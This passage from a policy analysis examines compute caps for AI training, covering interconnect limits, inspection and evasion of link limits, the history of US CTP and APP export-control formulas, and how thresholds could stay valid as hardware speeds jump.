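The devices would still need enough memory and fast enough links inside the pod. A trillion-weight model has 16 TB of training state, or 125 GB per device in a pod of 128. That is more than an H100 has but less than Nvidia's newest GPUs have. If the devices had only a little more memory than this, they would have to share the model, and at k = 1,000 each would need to receive about 11,000 GB/s from the others. With H100 links, which carry 450 GB/s in each direction, the run would take about seven and a half years. The pod limit would still delay the run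 in that case, because the devices' arithmetic would have sped up much more than their communication.

If each device could hold the whole model, it would need to receive only about 850 GB/s, less than twice what an H100 can receive. A photonic accelerator with ample memory could therefore avoid the pod limit with links only moderately faster than an H100's.

For a run that needs several pods, the slow outside link becomes a bigger obstacle as devices get faster, because each pod finishes its work sooner and then waits. But faster pods can serve more users, which requires more outside bandwidth. At k = 100, a pod serving text could process 4 million tokens per second and would need about 8.5 megabytes per second, 68 times the proposed limit.

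If the regulator raised the limit a hundredfold to allow this, a low-communication exchange of 8.1 GB would take about 650 seconds. An unrestricted H100 pod takes almost as long, 620 seconds, to process the 100 batches between exchanges. The faster pods would be idle 99% of the time but would train about as fast as unrestricted H100 pods do today. Compressing the text could avoid much of the increase in the limit, since Scher and Thiergart think a token might take less than one bit instead of 17.

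### How an inspector could measure links

The simplest method is to count network ports, cables and transceivers and multiply by their rated speeds. In the 32-chip cluster, an inspector would find 32 cables between the servers and the switch, with a total rating of 3.2 TB/s in both directions. The NVLink connections, which run over circuit boards inside the servers, provide another 28.8 TB/s. Counting only the visible cables would miss 90% of the total capacity. This method would work better for a limit on the capacity of connections leaving a pod, as long as the inspector could find all of them.

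Cluster management software can show operators how their chips are connected, and switches can record how much data passes through each port. O'Gara and colleagues question whether a regulator could rely on this software, because a dishonest owner might alter it cheaply. Data centres also use different equipment suppliers, network layouts and management programs. Each switch or network card has information only about the devices directly connected to it, so an inspector has to combine many records to see the whole cluster.

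Traffic records also measure use, not capacity. A link that carries little traffic during an inspection may be able to carry a training run the next day. Rated speed therefore matters more than traffic for a rule about capacity, though the reverse is true for a rule about joint training.

Encryption could make the limit harder to evade. If every AI chip encrypted the data it sent out, a regulator could control which chips received the keys to read it. The H100 already has hardware that encrypts its connection to the host computer, but O'Gara and colleagues think NVLink would probably need its own encryption hardware. Encryption would also protect models from theft, so chip makers have a commercial reason to add it.

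### How an owner could stay under a link limit

Traffic inside a package doesn't pass through any external link. If a manufacturer put the eight devices that share each layer in the example run into one package, the cluster would do the same calculations. But traffic between packages would average about 730 TB/s, compared with 2,300 TB/s between the original devices. The larger package would also lower the chip count, so a cap on either chips or interconnect capacity could encourage this design.

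An owner can also compress data before sending it. A limit in gigabytes per second applies to the data after compression, so compressing it a hundredfold has the same effect on training as raising the limit a hundredfold, apart from the extra computation and any loss of accuracy. Inspectors can't detect compression by counting ports, or by examining the traffic if it is encrypted.

An owner could also get around the cap by leaving installed fibres unlit, or running fast ports at a low setting, until an inspection is over. Optical links make this easier, because new transceivers at both ends can raise the speed of a fibre already in place. A rule could count the highest speed the installed hardware supports, but that would penalise operators who lay spare fibre for ordinary maintenance and growth.

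O'Gara and colleagues point out that chips could also communicate through the host computer's processor instead of their direct links, though this would probably be slower. An owner who managed to tamper with a few devices could use them to pass averaged gradients between supposedly separate clusters. A single insecure connection could therefore undermine a link limit, whereas evading a limit built into every chip's arithmetic would require tampering with every chip.

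## How can a cap stay valid when the hardware changes?

The US government has faced this problem before. From 1991 it used a single speed score to decide which computers needed an export licence. It raised the limit seven times between 1993 and January 2002, and replaced the score in 2006. Ordinary processors and cheap clusters made the limit hard to keep valid then, but officials tried or discussed an early version of almost every remedy available today.

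### How the old score added up processors

The score was called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), and its unit was a million theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. An exporter took the fastest rate at which each processor could calculate and multiplied it by an adjustment for the length of the numbers. The 2001 text of the regulations, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Category 4*, gives the adjustment as:

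adjustment = 1/3 + bit length / 96

A 64-bit operation therefore counted in full, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and an 8-bit operation as five-twelfths.

The exporter then took a weighted sum of the processors' speeds, starting with the fastest. In a machine whose processors didn't share memory, the first processor had a weight of 1, numbers 2 to 32 had 0.75, numbers 33 to 64 had 0.60, numbers 65 to 256 had 0.45, and any others had 0.30. If a processor's links carried less than 20 megabytes per second, its weight fell in proportion. Processors 2 to 12 were exempt from this reduction if they were faster than 50 MTOPS.

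The table works this out for a machine with 64 processors of 1,000 MTOPS each.

| Processors | Score with links of 10 MB/s | Score with links of 20 MB/s or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 to 12 | 8,250 | 8,250 |
| 13 to 32 | 7,500 | 15,000 |
| 33 to 64 | 9,600 | 19,200 |
| Total | 26,350 | 43,450 |

Simple addition would give 64,000. The formula reduced that by about a third for fast links and by more than half for slow ones, but link speeds above 20 megabytes per second did not raise the result further. An H100's NVLink connection is 45,000 times that speed, so the interconnect part of the formula would be a constant for modern hardware.

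CTP would have become stricter after a jump in per-chip performance. With fast links, 10,000 processors of 1,000 MTOPS score about 3.1 million. A hundred processors, each 100 times as fast, have the same combined peak but score about 6 million, because fewer of them get the low weights. That is reasonable in principle, since a few fast devices lose less time to communication than many slow ones. But the weights were fixed, so they could go out of date as easily as the limit.

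### How clusters outran the limit

Under the same text, exporters were not to add up the performance of processors connected by a local area network. Sixty-four desktop computers of 1,000 MTOPS each on an office network counted as separate machines, each far below the national-security threshold of 6,500 MTOPS. Exceptions let exporters ship faster machines to many countries without an individual licence, and in August 2000 the president raised the licensing level for countries such as China and Russia to 28,000 MTOPS.

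By 2000, people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Connecting the computers added only 10 to 30% to their cost. GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective.

Officials disagreed about how much the clusters mattered. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that they performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Staff at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software people had to schedule the work by hand. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) cites a Defense Department analysis that found clusters could not match a stand-alone machine, while the State Department argued that clusters had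 made high-performance computers impossible to control effectively. AI training now routinely runs on clusters, so a rule that ignored them would fail more completely today.

GAO calculated that the limit had grown nearly a thousandfold in eight years, with most of the changes in the last two. In January 2002 the president raised the licensing level for countries such as China, India and Russia from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls by consensus, still had a limit of 28,000. They agreed to change it that December, and a year later the US control list went from 28,000 to 190,000, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

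### Why Adjusted Peak Performance replaced it

Raising the limit didn't fix the way CTP scored computers. CTP counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had gained the ability to do so they could handle sound and video. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), this overstated their scientific capability by up to a factor of two. CTP also underrated vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers and which the government considered more important for national security.

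The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second (teraflops), and W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The bureau called 0.3 a rough approximation of how the two kinds compared in practice. The limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, so a vector machine needed a licence above 0.83 teraflops and an ordinary one above 2.5. APP does not count interconnect, and like CTP it leaves out processors joined by a local area network.

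The change was supposed to cut licence applications for these computers by about 90%, or six fewer over six months. The new formula was also supposed to be easier to calculate, but the bureau had to publish *Corrections to Rule that Implemented the New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2007) in March and *Additional Corrections to the Rule That Implemented the New Formula* (2007) in June.

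#### What a 64-bit measure misses

At a weight of 0.3, an H100's 64-bit speed gives it an APP of about 20, which reflects almost none of its value for training. A manufacturer could remove the 64-bit circuits and reduce the APP to zero without slowing AI work that uses shorter numbers. The 2006 rule explicitly assigns a rate of zero to any processor that can't handle 64-bit floating-point numbers, so Microsoft's planned optical computer would also have an APP of zero.

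CTP would have given these devices some credit. In 2006, officials were worried about weapons simulations, and removing short-number arithmetic made the measure better for that purpose. Developers later used that arithmetic to train large models. A score designed around one use can therefore fail when officials become concerned about another, even if everyone calculates it correctly.

#### The alternatives officials turned down

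Counting processors was among the alternatives suggested from 1999 onwards. GAO reports that industry representatives and members of a technical committee advising the Commerce Department thought a count would be simpler than CTP and wouldn't need rewriting as processors got faster. But committee members said a count was no better an indicator of performance, and the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. Very fast single processors and unusual designs would need exceptions, so an accelerator at k = 100 would need one.

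Others suggested adding memory or interconnect bandwidth to the formula. The bureau objected that all these alternatives were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did. Officials also considered controlling the networking equipment used to build clusters, but factories around the world already made it.

The advisory committee rejected a measure based on power use because two equally fast systems could get different ratings if their cases, power supplies or disk drives differed. It thought a standard benchmark called Linpack deserved further study, although its results changed with the operating system. Some companies told GAO that designers would find ways around any benchmark once a rule depended on it.

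### What today's procedures would allow after a jump

Suppose a regulator sets a limit equal to 1,000 H100s, and a device with k = 10 or k = 100 then goes on sale. The table shows how much computing power, in H100s, an owner of the new devices could assemble under different procedures.

| Procedure | k = 10 | k = 100 | How long this lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 devices, reviewed every two years | 10,000 | 100,000 | until a new limit takes effect |
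| 1,000 times the throughput of the best chip on sale | 10,000 | 100,000 | permanently, once the new device qualifies |
| Fixed throughput, unrated devices count as zero | no limit | no limit | until officials rate the device |
| Fixed throughput, unrated devices count as one H100 | 10,000 | 100,000 | until officials rate the device |
| Fixed throughput, unrated devices count at the maker's highest claim | 1,000 | 1,000 | from the first day, if the claim is accurate |

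#### Scheduled revision

In December 1997, a group of government, industry and academic specialists recommended that officials re-evaluate any computer export measure every two years. That might be often enough for a cap on the number of chips at k = 10. A thousand of these chips would need four years to complete the example run of 5 × 10^26 operations, so the run would be only half finished at a two-year review. At k = 100, with memory and links to match, the same run would take 145 days, and the developer could finish five of them between reviews.

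New limits also take time to become law. The Wassenaar members agreed on APP in December 2005, and the US rule followed within five months. The change to 190,000 MTOPS took a year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *December 2002 Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Agreement Implementation* (2003). Later increases in the APP limit took about seven months (the bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2012) and nine months (its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2016). Congress added to the delay by requiring the president to report at least 60 days before a change, and one of the levels announced in August 2000 could not take effect for 180 days.

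An agency acting alone can change its rules more quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its first AI-chip controls in October 2022 and revised them a year later. It published corrections and clarifications in April 2024 and made further changes in December 2024 and January 2025. Several of these were interim final rules, so the Bureau didn't have to wait for public comments. But frequent changes give exporters more rules to check, and changing a treaty would usually require its members' consent. When the United States raised its licensing threshold to 190,000 MTOPS on its own, GAO noted that American exporters gained an advantage over competitors in countries that still required licences at 28,000.

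The old limits went up, which suited manufacturers, and an industry group's letter prompted the January 2002 increase. If k jumped, a regulator would instead have to lower a chip cap, and owners would have to disconnect equipment they had already paid for, which few companies would ask for. A treaty could lower the cap automatically each year unless its members agreed otherwise, but this would keep up only with ordinary progress in hardware. At k = 100, a cut from 1,000 devices to 760 would still allow as much computing power as 76,000 H100s.

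A review may still produce a number that doesn't reflect the risk. Defense officials told GAO that the 190,000 limit was based on the market and on what the government thought it could control. Computers at or below that limit met 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs.

#### A threshold tied to the best chip on sale

Sandia National Laboratory proposed a way to update the limit without a new political decision each time. Every six months, or when a company asked, the commerce secretary would have 30 days to identify American processors that had entered mass production in the previous 180 days. The limit would be a multiple of one such processor's performance. To qualify, a processor might need 100 or 500 commercial sales, mainly in the United States.

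For an AI cap, this turns a throughput limit back into a chip count. If the multiple is 1,000 and a photonic accelerator at k = 100 reaches 500 sales, the limit rises to 100,000 H100s for everyone. A government that only wants to stop controlling widely available products might accept this. The US AI Diffusion Rule used similar logic for models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, its controls didn't apply to closed models less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. A treaty meant to keep everyone below a certain level of ability can't use such a threshold, because the limit would rise as the technology improved.

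The main disputes would be over what counts as "on sale". GAO found that neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", the terms the government had used to justify the limits of July 1999. Relying on forecasts makes such disputes worse. The president's case for 190,000 MTOPS rested on a prediction that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002, and it named ten manufacturers. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making such a server by May. The information had come from the industry, and the Commerce Department had done no formal study. Counting actual sales would avoid bad forecasts, but experts told GAO they doubted that sales data would be reliable.

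An index based on the world's 500 fastest computers would react more slowly. If any machine fast enough to rank 500th needed a licence, a handful of new photonic clusters would barely move the limit, but it would rise once hundreds of owners had them. The list also depends partly on owners answering a questionnaire, so a secret cluster wouldn't appear on it.

#### A body that assigns conversion factors

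A technical body could leave the throughput limit alone and decide how many H100s each new device counts as. This addresses the source of a jump, and the body would need to test each product only once instead of in every data centre. It would need staff who understand new hardware and a laboratory with access to it. GAO suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US measurement agency, might take part in a review of the old controls because it already studied how to evaluate computers.

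The history of CTP suggests that replacing a formula is likely to be slow, even after its validity is in doubt. Government and industry specialists agreed by 2000 that CTP was no longer valid. The Commerce Department told GAO in 2002 that replacing it would require a change in the law. The Defense and Energy departments ran benchmark tests in 2004, the United States proposed the new limit to its partners in April 2005, and the rule took effect a year later. Scoring a new product under an existing formula was much faster, because manufacturers did it themselves.

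Conversion can also reverse the order of limits. To translate old limits into APP, the Bureau of Industry and Security looked for a chip whose CTP matched each limit, calculated its APP and rounded up. Chips with similar CTP scores could have very different 64-bit speeds, so the new limit depended heavily on which chip the bureau chose. One provision's limit of 12,000 MTOPS became 0.003 weighted teraflops, while another's limit of 28,000 MTOPS became 0.002.

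Manufacturers would contest factors that reduced their sales, and honest specialists could also disagree. The 1997 group found that delivered performance could differ from the CTP rating by up to a factor of two. A body could limit the delay from such disputes by publishing a provisional factor within a fixed number of days and correcting it after further tests. It would still need the power to act on its findings. The Commerce Department's advisory committee reported clusters of 70,000 MTOPS in May 1999, but fifteen months later the government set a limit of 28,000.

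#### A default for hardware with no agreed factor

The rule needs a default way to count a device until a body has rated it. CTP had fallback rules for unusual processors. If a processor working with whole numbers couldn't add, the exporter used its multiplication speed, and if it could do neither, the exporter used its fastest arithmetic operation. For special logic processors that did no standard arithmetic, the score was results per second multiplied by the bit length and divided by 64. APP dropped this approach and gave a zero to anything without 64-bit arithmetic.

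The opposite default is to require a licence for every unrated device. The 2001 control list did this for optical and neural computers by listing them with no minimum speed. A similar rule for AI accelerators would keep a very fast unrated device under the cap, but it would also put a university with one slow photonic prototype through the same licensing process as a large developer.

Counting the maker's highest claimed speed, at the longest input bit length, would cause fewer such problems. Lightelligence's PACE would score about 66 TPP, so a cap of 12 million TPP would allow roughly 183,000 PACE devices, but only seven devices at k = 100. An owner who thought the claim was exaggerated could submit test results and ask for a lower factor. The companies that know the hardware best would then bear the cost of testing and be penalized for inflated advertising.

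The method would sometimes overcount harmless devices. For example, 330 units of ACCEL, the vision chip with fixed optics, would reach 12 million TPP, so a camera company might have to apply for a lower factor. The method also fails if a developer builds a chip only for itself and makes no claims about its performance. The rule could require a licence for such a chip until someone has tested it.

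A cap also needs a rule for optical hardware that owners can upgrade. Specialists consulted by GAO suggested rating a computer by the highest performance its owner could reach by upgrading it, so a machine with four processor slots would count as four processors even if it shipped with one. A photonic device could likewise be rated at the speed it would reach with every supported laser and detector installed. Critics told GAO that such ratings would be hard to reproduce, and future components could exceed what the manufacturer supported at the time of sale.

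### Combining throughput and network speed

A rule that uses two measures has to say whether a cluster must exceed both or only one. Executive Order 14110 required both high throughput and fast networking. Some older export rules needed only one. One entry in the 2001 text covered certain circuit boards if they could be combined in groups of 16 or more processors or if their channels carried more than 40 megabytes per second in total. The 2008 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Category 4* controlled computers above the APP limit, and separately controlled equipment for connecting computers at more than 1.25 gigabytes per second.

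Consider thresholds of 12 million TPP and 100 gigabits per second between machines.

| Site | TPP counted | Network between machines | Both required | Either enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 H100s in ordinary servers | 32 million | 400 Gbit/s | covered | covered |
| One pod of 128 devices at k = 100 | 203 million | 10 Gbit/s, to the outside only | missed | covered |
| 1,000 optical devices that officials score as zero | 0 | 400 Gbit/s | missed | covered |
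| Laboratory with 64 H100s | 1 million | 400 Gbit/s | not covered | covered |
| Video service with no accelerators | 0 | 400 Gbit/s | not covered | covered |

The pod has the same peak throughput as 12,800 H100s. With enough memory and fast enough internal links, it could perform 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, in about 23 days at 40% utilisation. The stricter test doesn't cover it because all of its heavy traffic stays inside one machine. Officials could count the internal links as networking, but a manufacturer could then put the devices in a single package or on one wafer, which would leave no such links to count.

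A network condition made sense when large amounts of computing power always came from many machines. As each chip does more, the systems with the most concentrated computing power are the least likely to need a fast external network. A rule that applies only to systems above both a computing-power threshold and a network threshold therefore misses the systems it most needs to cover.

Throughput alone would cover the pod. The separate network trigger is useful in the row with the optical devices, where the throughput score has failed and fast links are the only visible sign of a cluster. The last two rows show its drawback, which is that the many companies, hospitals and universities with fast networks would all have to deal with the regulator.

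Paperwork might be a small part of that burden. In 2001 the Commerce Department received only 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one. Checking what happened to exported machines was much harder, and more than 700 checks in China were outstanding in January 2002, according to GAO. An either/or rule that brought in thousands of harmless sites would take inspectors away from the few that matter.

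The 2008 list reduced the burden by exempting ordinary network adapters, passive equipment and connections inside a computer. An AI rule could go further by applying the network trigger only to sites with at least 16 accelerators of any kind, and by requiring a report instead of a licence. The trigger would then no longer cover the video service, and the laboratory would file a report. The owner of the 1,000 optical devices would also have to report them, and officials would learn from this that they needed a conversion factor. Ten unrated devices at k = 100 would still fall below the minimum of 16, but at their maker's claimed speed they would count as 15.8 million TPP and exceed the throughput limit.
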